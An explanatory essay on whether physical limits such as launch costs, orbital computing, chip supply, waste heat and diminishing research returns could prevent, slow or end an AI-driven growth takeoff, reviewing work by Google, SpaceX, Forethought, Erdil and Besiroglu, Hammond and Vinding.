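Fast protons and cosmic rays outside the atmosphere gradually damage chips and sometimes flip bits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of Google's AI chips, a Trillium TPU, in a proton beam while it was running. They expected a shielded chip in orbit to receive about 750 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, over five years. The memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads, and the rest of the chip still worked at 15,000.

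Bit flips are more of a problem, especially for training. The chip made about one undetected error per 17 rads. At the expected 150 rads a year, that is one error per chip every six weeks, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable for answering questions. But a training run on 10,000 such chips would have one every six minutes. They say the effect on training needs further study.

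Training also requires chips to exchange data much faster than existing satellites can. Commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, while Google wants about 10,000. Laser beams spread out as they travel, so the satellites would have to fly close together to reach that rate. The paper's example has 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central point, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Google has sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a laboratory bench, but nobody has flown satellites in such a formation.

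Another option is to build one large structure. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose hanging computers and solar panels along a tether to provide 2 to 20 megawatts. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining the panels, chips and radiators in a single sheet, where neighbouring chips can communicate through half a metre of copper. These designs avoid formation flying, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that anything much bigger than a rocket needs people or robots to assemble it in space and is harder to move out of the way of debris.

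On Earth, a technician replaces a failed chip. In orbit, the simplest solution is to launch spare chips, which adds mass and cost.

### The price of a kilogram in orbit

Google argues that launch would stop being prohibitively expensive at about $200 a kilogram. It used SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites as a model. One weighs 575 kilograms, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years.

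| Launch price | Launch cost per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| $3,600 a kilogram (Google's figure for 2025) | $14,700 |
| $300 a kilogram | $1,200 |
| $200 a kilogram | $810 |

American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year for each kilowatt of electricity, so launch at $200 a kilogram would cost about as much as power on the ground.

Google expects the price of launching a kilogram to reach $200 by about 2035 if SpaceX's prices keep falling as they have, by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. Going from $1,800 to $200 would take almost ten doublings, or 370,000 more tonnes. That is about 180 flights a year for ten years by Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. The price can't fall below the cost of fuel, which is about $8 a kilogram.

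This comparison favors space because it leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Computing in orbit would save only the electricity bill, and five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. Even free power and free launch would save little if the satellite were expensive. Google, which hopes to build the system, says its estimate is not a full economic analysis.

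SpaceX has been more cautious with investors than in public. It warned in its prospectus that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies must list such risks by law, so the warning is weak evidence that the plan will fail, but it does show that SpaceX hasn't yet proved the technology.

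The energy used for launch is a smaller obstacle. If a Starship burned 1,100 tonnes of methane to lift 200 tonnes of satellites, and each tonne of satellite generated 70 kilowatts, the satellites would take about a month and a half to produce as much energy as the methane contained.

### Plans and tests as of late 2026

Google launched its first test satellite for this plan, Project Suncatcher, on 1 October 2026. It carries four TPUs and about one kilowatt of solar panels, and Google has confirmed contact with it, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. The satellite will test how radiation and heat affect the chips. Google plans to launch two more in 2027 to test the laser links, according to Mynavi News' *Google、宇宙AIデータセンター構想「Project Suncatcher」で初の試験衛星打ち上げ* (2026).

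SpaceX's plans are far larger. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX described them as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines for deploying satellites.

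The FCC approved the plan on 25 November over objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, as the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports. The FCC requires SpaceX to have its first satellite working by November 2033, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, and to launch them all by 2040, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*.

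SpaceX hopes to move much sooner. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, gives 2028 as the earliest date for the first satellites. In August its chief executive, Elon Musk, said 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026).

Other companies have applied too. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications for 88,000 satellites from the start-up Starcloud and 51,600 from Blue Origin.

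The objectors worry mainly about collisions. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) answers that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. That percentage is a poor measure of collision risk, because satellites move at over seven kilometres a second and their paths cross. SpaceX's record of steering thousands of Starlink satellites is better evidence that it could avoid collisions, though the proposed million satellites would be about a hundred times as many.

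The filing also shows that about 499,000 satellites, half the total, would follow sun-synchronous orbits in near-constant sunlight. The other half would circle closer to the equator and typically spend about a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow.

### Satellites launched from Earth

A million satellites would add far less computing than Earth's heat limit leaves room for. According to SpaceX's *Starmind* page, each AI1 satellite would run 120 kilowatts of computing on average, so a million would run 120 gigawatts. That is five times the top of the range for AI's power use in 2025, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more, while the heat limit on Earth leaves room for growth of more than three orders of magnitude.

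The satellites would also need the same chips as data centres on the ground. Each AI1 satellite holds about 72 Nvidia chips, so a million satellites would need about 72 million, or nearly three years of output at the rate Digitimes forecasts for 2027. Putting chips in orbit avoids the wait for grid connections and permits, but it doesn't speed up ASML's production of lithography machines.

SpaceX plans to make its own chips in a project called Terafab, whose long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. The processors in the Digitimes forecast would use about 56 gigawatts, so Terafab would have to produce about 18 times as much as the whole industry is expected to produce in 2027. Terafab would still be on Earth and need the same kinds of machines as other chip factories.

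The need to replace old satellites also limits the size of the fleet. SpaceX says that Starship could eventually carry "millions of tons" to orbit each year. At AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton, five million tons a year would add 350 gigawatts of computing annually. If satellites last five years, the fleet would stop growing at 1.75 terawatts, because from then on every new satellite would replace an old one. That would be about 70 times AI's power use in 2025, but still far below what the heat limit allows on the ground. Five million tons of old satellites would also fall into the atmosphere every year unless operators moved them elsewhere, and SpaceX accepts that the effects of re-entry need study.

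Room in orbit near Earth is also fairly limited. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the dawn-dusk band to hold terawatts of computing, not thousands of terawatts.

### Factories on the Moon and asteroids

Making satellites from material already in space would remove most of the mass that has to be launched from Earth. A kilogram needs about 63 megajoules to escape Earth's gravity and only 2.8 to escape the Moon's. Because the Moon has no air, an electric track could launch material off its surface without a rocket. Lunar rock contains plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron, the main ingredients of solar panels, cables and frames.

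At AI1's weight per kilowatt, a millionth of the Moon's mass would provide enough material for about 5 million terawatts of computing, 30 times the power of the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

Chips would be the hardest part to make on the Moon, because a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers and the Moon has none. But chips are light, so Earth could keep exporting them. If chips and other hard-to-make parts made up 5% of a satellite's mass, launching five million tons a year would support 35 terawatts instead of 1.75. Chip production on Earth would then limit growth more than launch would.

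Asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome, but trips to them can take months or years, which slows growth. Under the formula for construction lags, an economy that would grow at 0.79 a year without delays grows at 0.37 if material takes two years to become working equipment, so its doubling time rises from 11 months to 22. The Moon is only a few days away, so it looks like the better place to start.

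None of this industry exists yet. The risk warning in SpaceX's prospectus describes both lunar manufacturing and orbital computing as in their early stages.

### A swarm around the Sun

Capturing most of the Sun's output would take a swarm of separate collectors, often called a Dyson swarm. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg sketched how to build one in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), a paper about how a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. Their material is the planet Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. The swarm grows in a loop:

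1. Collectors in space supply power to machines on Mercury.
2. The machines mine the planet and launch the material into space.
3. Factories turn the material into more collectors.
4. The new collectors supply more power for mining.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors convert a third of the sunlight they catch and that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off Mercury. The rest goes into mining, processing and losses. They also allow five years to turn the material into working collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes about 31 years.

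The growth formula gives a similar answer. If a collector weighs one kilogram per square metre, lifting each square metre off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, or 90 including the other uses of energy. A square metre of collector generates 90 megajoules in just over eight hours, so the five-year delay slows growth much more than the energy requirement does. With both included, the swarm doubles about every six months. Starting from one square kilometre, it would surround the Sun in about 29 years.

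However, this leaves out waste heat on Mercury. Even at 1,000 kelvin, much hotter than midday there now, Mercury's surface could radiate only 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. If nine-tenths of the energy became heat there, lifting enough material for a complete swarm would take about 25,000 years. To bring the time back to about 29 years, builders would have to do nearly all the processing in space and use launchers that turned just 1% of their energy into heat on the planet.

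A partial swarm would be enough for most purposes. Even with the inefficient launchers, it would take the machines about 26 years to lift enough material to catch a thousandth of the Sun's light. That would supply 20 million times as much electricity as solar panels on all of Earth's land. The design is physically plausible in outline, but it assumes machines that can mine, manufacture and do their own repairs without people, and nobody knows how long it would take to develop them.

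### What distance still limits

Even a complete swarm would be limited by the Sun's finite output. An industry that doubled every 14 months would use up Forethought's extra nine orders of magnitude in 35 years.

Distance also limits what the swarm can compute. Light takes 8.3 minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth and 6.4 minutes to cross Mercury's orbit. Separate AI workers would lose little time to these delays. If each worked alone for a day between messages, a 6.4-minute delay would take up less than half a per cent of its time.

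Training a single model is different, because its chips normally exchange results after every step. A signal crosses a kilometre-wide cluster in a few millionths of a second. If the chips were spread across Mercury's orbit, waiting for the signal would make a ten-second step about 40 times as long. Developers could let distant groups of chips exchange results less often, but the groups would then partly be training separate models.

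Links also carry less data over long distances. Google's design can send about 10 terabits a second across 300 kilometres with a five-watt laser and ten-centimetre telescopes. The rate falls with the square of the distance, so the same equipment would send only about 60 bits a second across Mercury's orbit. Telescopes ten metres wide at both ends would raise that to about 6 gigabits a second, still less than existing satellite links can carry.

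Within these limits, one tightly linked computation could not use the whole swarm, but it could still be far larger than anything possible on Earth. A patch of swarm one light-second across could generate 2 × 10²⁰ watts, over a thousand times the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

### When would space have to be ready?

To prevent a plateau on Earth, industry in space would have to be large by the time AI reached Earth's heat limit. The table shows when AI would reach that limit if it started from 24 gigawatts in 2025 and eventually got 30% of the electricity that the limit allows.

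| Growth in AI's power use | Limit with nuclear power (51 terawatts for AI) | Limit with panels on darker ground (612 terawatts for AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% a year | 2074 | 2090 |
| 30% a year | 2054 | 2064 |
| 50% a year | 2044 | 2050 |
| Doubling every 14 months | 2038 | 2042 |

Google's target of $200 a kilogram by about 2035 would come before all these dates. The price might not need to fall that far, because companies that couldn't get more power on Earth at any price might well pay $1,000 a kilogram. At 70 kilowatts per ton, a kilowatt of computing weighs about 14 kilograms, so launching it at that price would cost about $14,000, less than half the price of a single H100 in 2023.

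Even with cheap launch, growth could continue at the old pace only if factories in space were already making most of the satellites from local material. Doubling AI's power use from 51 terawatts would take about 730 million tons of additional satellites. A fleet that depended on launching five million tons a year would never exceed 1.75 terawatts.

Those factories would have to start growing years before their full output was needed. Suppose AI's power use grows by 50% a year and reaches 51 terawatts in 2044, and industry in space doubles every 14 months. Starting with one gigawatt of satellites, that industry would take 18 years to reach 51 terawatts, so it would have to start in 2026. Starting with the 1.75 terawatts that launches from Earth could support, it would take less than six years and could start in 2038. If it doubled every six months, as in the Mercury design, it could start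 with one gigawatt as late as 2036.

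## Would the limits prevent a takeoff, slow it or only end it?

Industry in space would come too late to help the early part of a takeoff, so most of that growth would have to happen on Earth. The limits on software, chips and power determine how far AI could advance on Earth, and its speed would depend on how these three interact.

### How much room is there in total?

Forethought adds its estimates together to get a ceiling for each of three kinds of intelligence explosion, which differ by which feedback loops are running. The table gives the room for growth in orders of magnitude.

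| What AI improves | Software | Chip efficiency | Power on Earth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | none | none | 13 |
| Software and chip design | 13 | 6 | none | 19 |
| Software, chip design and chip production | 13 | 6 | 5 | 24 |

Capturing all the Sun's output would raise the last total to 33. A month later Forethought cut the software estimate to 12, which lowers each total by one.

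Software makes up more than half of even the largest total on Earth, and its basis is weak:

1. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning.
2. Forethought assumes that GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10²⁹ operations to train. It gets this number by assuming that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If a chip's operations are as useful as a brain's, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. That leaves 5 orders of magnitude to gain.
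4. Better data than people learn from, and better algorithms than the brain's, might add another 4 to 12.
5. The total is 9 to 17, and 13 is the midpoint.

Nobody has measured anything in step 4, and the top of the final range is 100 million times the bottom. The 5 orders of magnitude in step 3 also depend on how much computation it takes to train the first AI with human-level ability. If it took only 10²⁷ operations, there would be two fewer orders of magnitude to gain.

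A more cautious calculation combines 9 orders of magnitude from software, the 130-fold improvement that conventional chips still allow, and the 2,100-fold increase in power that the heat limit allows with nuclear plants. The total is about 14 orders of magnitude instead of 24.

Forethought treats an increase of roughly three orders of magnitude in effective compute as one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that measure, if effective compute keeps improving AI as it has so far, Forethought's own total would leave room for eight more such jumps and the cautious total for almost five. Limits this high could prevent a takeoff only if growth became very slow long before reaching them.

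### Better software on the same chips

Software improvements alone cut the computing needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). It halved about every nine months. But researchers found these improvements while their supply of chips was growing fast, so the record doesn't show what they would have found with a fixed supply.

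If AI did the research, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether progress then accelerated would depend on the returns to software research, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose that software twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Then:

**time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)**

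If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, and there are twice as many researchers to do it, so progress continues at the same pace. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 9,000 years |
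| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 1.3 years |

Forethought uses a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating on its own. That range allows for anything from a rapid explosion to a process that almost stops, so the central estimate deserves little confidence.

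Returns to hardware research look higher. Each doubling of research on chips has historically led to about five doublings of computing per dollar, although returns should fall as chips approach their physical limits. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip design together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

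If *r* were 1.2, software could improve a thousandfold in about three years. A chip supply growing 30% a year would only slightly more than double in that time, so a shortage of lithography machines or copper would hardly affect the early part of a software explosion, unless the research itself needed more chips. The time needed to train a new model, now about three months, might be a bigger obstacle. In this example the seventh doubling would take only three months, so later ones would need faster training or improvements that don't require a new model.

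### Does the research need more chips?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and many tests involve training a model. With a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, most might spend their time waiting to use them. Critics of the idea of a software explosion think this shortage of chips would stop it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when that would happen. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, researchers can make up for scarce computing by designing experiments more carefully, but if it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computing. The table shows the effect of having 1,000 times as many researchers without adding chips, assuming both inputs are equally important at the start.

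| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in useful research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | Twofold |
| 0 | None |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers can increase useful effort only up to a limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, having a million times as many researchers would only double it.

Whitfill and Wu then put research effort, *F*, into an equation for how fast algorithms of quality *A* improve:

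**rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ**

Here θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ measures whether improvements become easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. In these terms, *r* is λ/(1 − φ). On a fixed stock of chips, three cases follow:

- **Elasticity above 1:** progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.
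- **Elasticity of exactly 1:** progress accelerates if *r*, multiplied by the weight of labour in research, is above 1. If *r* were 2 for labour and computing together and labour's weight were one half, the product would be 1, just short of acceleration.
- **Elasticity below 1:** progress accelerates only if φ is above 1. But then a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

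One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes a software explosion possible.

A second version of the model counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs instead of raw computing. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew quickly. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and almost rules out a software explosion.

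Neither result is strong evidence. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, that assumption alone keeps the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its answer.

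Supporters of a software explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that past algorithmic improvements made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep speeding up. This argument holds if small experiments are informative. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest training run, more efficient algorithms help both equally, and the number of experiments that fit on the chips stays the same.

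The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test a thousandth the size of a full training run reliably predicts the result, a company can run a thousand tests in place of one full run. That gain is large, but it happens only once, so it can't keep up with an endlessly growing number of researchers. The gains could keep up if AI systems became steadily better at learning from small tests.

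For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the middle case, an elasticity of 1, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories would then produce about 126 times as much research. The question remains open for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI systems could replace human researchers, but leaves a full account of computing's role to later work.

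Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the whole loop is now. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself, without more chips or people, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculate from speed-ups reported by AI engineers that the gain has been roughly 9% a point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold rise in productivity, short of the fourfold rise needed.

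They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and find that the gain per point has been increasing. If it is roughly right, a halt in the growth of the chip supply would now slow AI progress, so shortages matter more today than they would during a self-sustaining software explosion. The chip supply can also grow, because AI that makes the economy more productive brings in money for more chips.

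### How long would growth on Earth last?

Forethought's estimate of the extra power available on Earth, a 300,000-fold increase, is a little over 18 doublings.

| Doubling time | Based on | Time to grow 300,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | ASML's expansion plans | 47 years |
| 14 months | Binder's slower estimate for an automated economy | 21 years |
| 1 year | A round number | 18 years |
| 2 weeks | Near the physical bound on building solar power | 8 months |

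The last row is a bound rather than a forecast because it is based on Binder's hypothetical solar power system and leaves out the slow first doubling.

If waste heat limited growth to 2,100-fold, there would be room for 11 doublings instead of 18. They would take 11 years at one doubling a year, or about five months at one every two weeks.

### How a fixed resource slows growth

These times assume that growth continues at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling. A resource in fixed supply would normally slow growth earlier. A standard way to model this is:

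**output = K^0.9 × R^0.1**

*K* stands for everything people can build more of, such as robots, chips and power stations. *R* is a resource whose supply never changes, such as land. Suppose that people always reinvest the same share of output and that nothing wears out. Each unit of *K* then pays for new capital in proportion to *K*^(−0.1), so an economy with ten times as much capital grows 21% more slowly. Solving the equation for growth over time gives:

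**growth rate of capital = 10 / t**

Capital grows at a rate of 10/*t* a year, so if its initial growth rate is 0.5 a year, *t* starts at 20 years. Output grows at nine-tenths of the rate of capital, or 9/*t*.

| Years passed | Growth rate of capital | Capital (start = 1) | Capital if growth had stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 58 | 148 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1,024 | 22,000 |
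| 80 | 0.10 | 9.8 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Growth never stops in this model, but it is no longer exponential. If equipment wears out, growth eventually stops, because replacing old equipment takes all reinvestment. Suppose capital wears out at a rate of 0.05 a year and initially grows at 0.5 a year after replacements. Growth ends when new equipment per unit of capital has fallen from 0.55 to 0.05 a year, a factor of 11. The size of the economy at that point depends on the weight of the fixed resource.

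| Weight of the fixed resource | Capital when growth stops (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 billion |
| 0.3 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 121 |

Where growth ends therefore depends largely on how much of production the fixed resource accounts for. Growth has an enormous amount of room if that share is small, but fairly little if it is half.

All of this assumes that more capital can partly make up for the missing resource. If it can't, the resource sets a fixed limit on computing. Electricity limits chips of a given design in this way. If each chip needs a kilowatt and no power is left, another chip adds no computing. Over several years the limit can rise, because engineers can design chips that do more with each joule. Once chips could become no more efficient, the limit would be fixed again.

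Growth that depends on a finite resource can also reverse when the resource runs out. Suppose a fuel would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use. If use doubled every year, the fuel would run out in about nine and a half years, when people would be burning it almost 700 times as fast as today. Output would then fall to whatever level other energy sources could support. An AI industry that relied on gas and never switched to sunlight or nuclear power would face this risk, while one that ran on sunlight would level off instead.

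Research can outweigh the effect of a fixed resource. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider an economy that also invests in better technology. If AI can do all the work, their model gives accelerating growth whenever:

**returns to research + weight of the inputs people can build > 1**

A study of the American economy puts the returns to research at 0.32. With a fixed resource of weight 0.1, the sum is 0.32 + 0.9 = 1.22, which is above 1, so growth would accelerate until it met a hard limit. The fixed resource would need a weight of more than 0.32 to prevent this. This assumes that returns to research stay at 0.32, but they might fall as technology approaches its limits.

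### A takeoff that slows itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models falling returns within AI research itself. He borrows an idea from epidemics, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one other. For AI research, the reproduction number is:

**strength of feedback × share of gains that reach the next system ÷ rate at which research gets harder**

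If the number is above one, an improvement in AI leads to a larger improvement in the next generation, while if it is below one, the effects of an improvement die away. In the main version of the model, current methods can't go beyond a certain frontier, and research gets harder without limit as AI approaches it. The number must therefore eventually fall below one.

Burtsev compares several feedback strengths while keeping the frontier the same. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the frontier and superintelligence four-fifths of the way.

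| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With the strongest feedback, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year, and the reproduction number falls below one only afterwards, so the frontier ends the takeoff but doesn't prevent it. With weak feedback, the same frontier slows progress so much that nobody would call it a takeoff. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, and nobody has measured the actual strength.

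The model also includes a limit on hardware. In Burtsev's example, running a superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing as running an AGI, and the available computing grows at 0.25 a year, close to the pace of ASML's plans. If there is eight times as much computing as AGI needs when it arrives, there will be enough for superintelligence about ten years later. In the scenario with a feedback strength of 3, the software takes 12 years, so hardware causes no delay. In the fastest scenario, the software is ready in under six months, but enough chips to run it become available almost ten years later.

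That delay depends entirely on the assumed factor of 100. If better software let a superintelligence run on the computing already available, there would be no delay. On the other hand, Burtsev's example assumes that a chip shortage limits only the use of new systems. If it also limited experiments, the feedback would weaken. He accepts that more computing could strengthen the feedback or shorten development, but leaves this out of the example.

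### Are the limits too far away to matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" (1–10%) that fundamental physical limits would prevent explosive growth after AI had automated most work. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous record. They give a higher probability, 10–33%, to the objection that land, energy or capital would grow too slowly to allow such growth.

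The first estimate is that computers on Earth could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations a year. If matching a human brain takes 10²³ operations a year, those computers could run 10¹⁷ virtual workers, about 10 million times the world's population.

This is far too optimistic for any computer that engineers now know how to build. Conventional chips at their efficiency ceiling, running on the 51 terawatts of nuclear power that the heat limit allows for AI, would perform about 5 × 10³⁵ operations a year, some 20,000 times fewer. They could still run about 5 trillion virtual workers, or around 600 for each living person, before allowing for cooling and other overheads. Even if each worker needed 100 times as much computing, there would be about six per person, so Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion holds despite the large error in its main number.

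Their second estimate is more doubtful. They note that about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, which leaves room for roughly a hundredfold expansion. Growth of 30% a year would use up that room in under 18 years. If automation spread over 40 years, the same expansion would average only 12% a year, too slow to count as explosive. A limit can therefore prevent explosive growth if automation is slow, but only end it if automation is fast.

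Erdil and Besiroglu also begin with a historical argument. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since farming began, and one new bottleneck, human population growth, appeared in that time. From this, they use a statistical rule for rare events to estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower the figure because labour and capital appear to contribute more than enough to output for growth to accelerate. But a single historical example is very little evidence for any percentage.

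Overall, they think explosive economic growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives. That estimate is about the economy rather than AI capabilities. A software explosion could produce extremely capable AI while factories, and therefore most measured output, grew slowly.

### Diminishing returns and limited consumption

Hammond replied to Erdil and Besiroglu in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects an intelligence explosion and a large, temporary acceleration of the economy, but he struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting.

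Hammond's main objection is that models of explosive growth are very sensitive to how output scales with capital. Growth can continue forever if output rises exactly in proportion to capital, but diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent is even slightly below 1. He doubts that new ideas would offset those diminishing returns, because research is becoming less productive. The United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

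The mathematics is right, but diminishing returns can take a long time to end a boom. In the model with a fixed resource of weight 0.1, the exponent is 0.9, below the 1 needed to sustain exponential growth. If capital initially grew at 0.5 a year, output would still grow by more than 30% a year for about 14 years, increasing almost 130-fold. Diminishing returns would have to be much stronger than in that model to prevent this. Hammond's argument is better evidence that the boom would end than that it would never start. This is close to what he predicts.

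Hammond also argues that growth depends on people buying what the economy produces. Customers would tire of pizza however efficiently a pizzeria made it, and a collector with hundreds of cars has only 24 hours a day to drive them. If owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. As automated goods became cheap, people would also spend a larger share of their income on services that need human workers, and those services would hold back growth.

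Erdil and Besiroglu examine a similar bottleneck. They consider a case in which people had to do a quarter of all tasks, and other goods were poor substitutes for what those tasks produce. If output of everything else became unlimited and workers moved into the remaining tasks, the total value of output would rise eightfold. Growth would then reach 30% a year only if the change took less than eight years. If people had to do a tenth of tasks, output would rise 32-fold, and the change could take up to about 13 years with growth still at 30%. These one-time gains would fit Hammond's forecast of a temporary boom quite well.

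Hammond's objection casts more doubt on forecasts of economic growth than on an AI takeoff, because governments and companies might want more computing for research, weapons or competition even if households did not want to consume more. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that chip production, energy use and military strength could all grow explosively even if measured output did not.

### Have technology and growth already peaked?

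In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding thinks many technologies are already close to their limits. Electric motors are about 90% efficient, so a perfect motor would need only a tenth less electricity. The best solar cells turn over 40% of sunlight into electricity, which leaves room for less than a 2.5-fold improvement. He adds that Moore's law is ending and that the growth of the world's fastest supercomputers began to slow between 2010 and 2013.

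Once efficiency reaches its limit, further gains in efficiency can't drive growth, but a civilisation with perfectly efficient motors could still build more of them, and more power stations to run them. Chips are also further from their efficiency limit than motors are.

Vinding considers the rapid rise in computing for the largest AI training runs from 2012 to 2018 as a possible counterexample. He replies that the rise seemed to have stopped after 2018 and looked unsustainable, since the AI company DeepMind lost over a billion dollars from 2016 to 2018. But the rise continued, with GPT-3 and GPT-4 each using far more computing than the model before it.

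His point about bottlenecks has held up better. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents worked on software, hardware production and energy would soon limit them, and speeding up AI would again require growth in the whole economy. He also thinks that progress in software has largely followed progress in hardware. This is the same dispute as the one over experiments, and the evidence doesn't settle it. If small experiments are informative enough, software could improve a lot before the rest of the economy had to grow too.

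Vinding's argument about the distant future relies partly on Tom Murphy's calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, solar panels would have to cover all of Earth's land in less than 350 years. Vinding concludes that growth must fall almost to zero soon on a cosmic timescale, but accepts that how it will get there is an open question. The much faster growth that Hanson forecasts would also fall to near zero, but sooner.

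Vinding's stronger argument comes from recent history. The world economy grew about 6% a year in 1965, and has since doubled three times while its growth rate has fallen to about 3%. In earlier history, three doublings usually brought faster growth. Vinding also cites this slowdown against David Roodman's statistical model, which predicts much higher future growth. Nearly all growth rates from 1600 to 1970 are near the top of the model's predicted range, while those from 1980 to 2019 are near the bottom and generally sinking, so the model fits worse as time goes on.

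In Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred theory, people produce the ideas that drive economic growth, so growth slowed in the late twentieth century because population growth did. AI workers would remove that limit because companies could build more of them whenever they had the money. On this view, the slowdown is a good reason not to extend the old curve of accelerating growth, but it is weak evidence about an economy where machines can do people's work.

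Vinding also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who points out that technology has been improving itself for decades. Intel used its own chips to design faster ones, yet its growth still slowed. But faster chips didn't give Intel more engineers, so only the computing part of its research effort grew with each generation. AI that could replace the engineers would strengthen this feedback loop, though it would still have to wait for factories to make the chips it designed.
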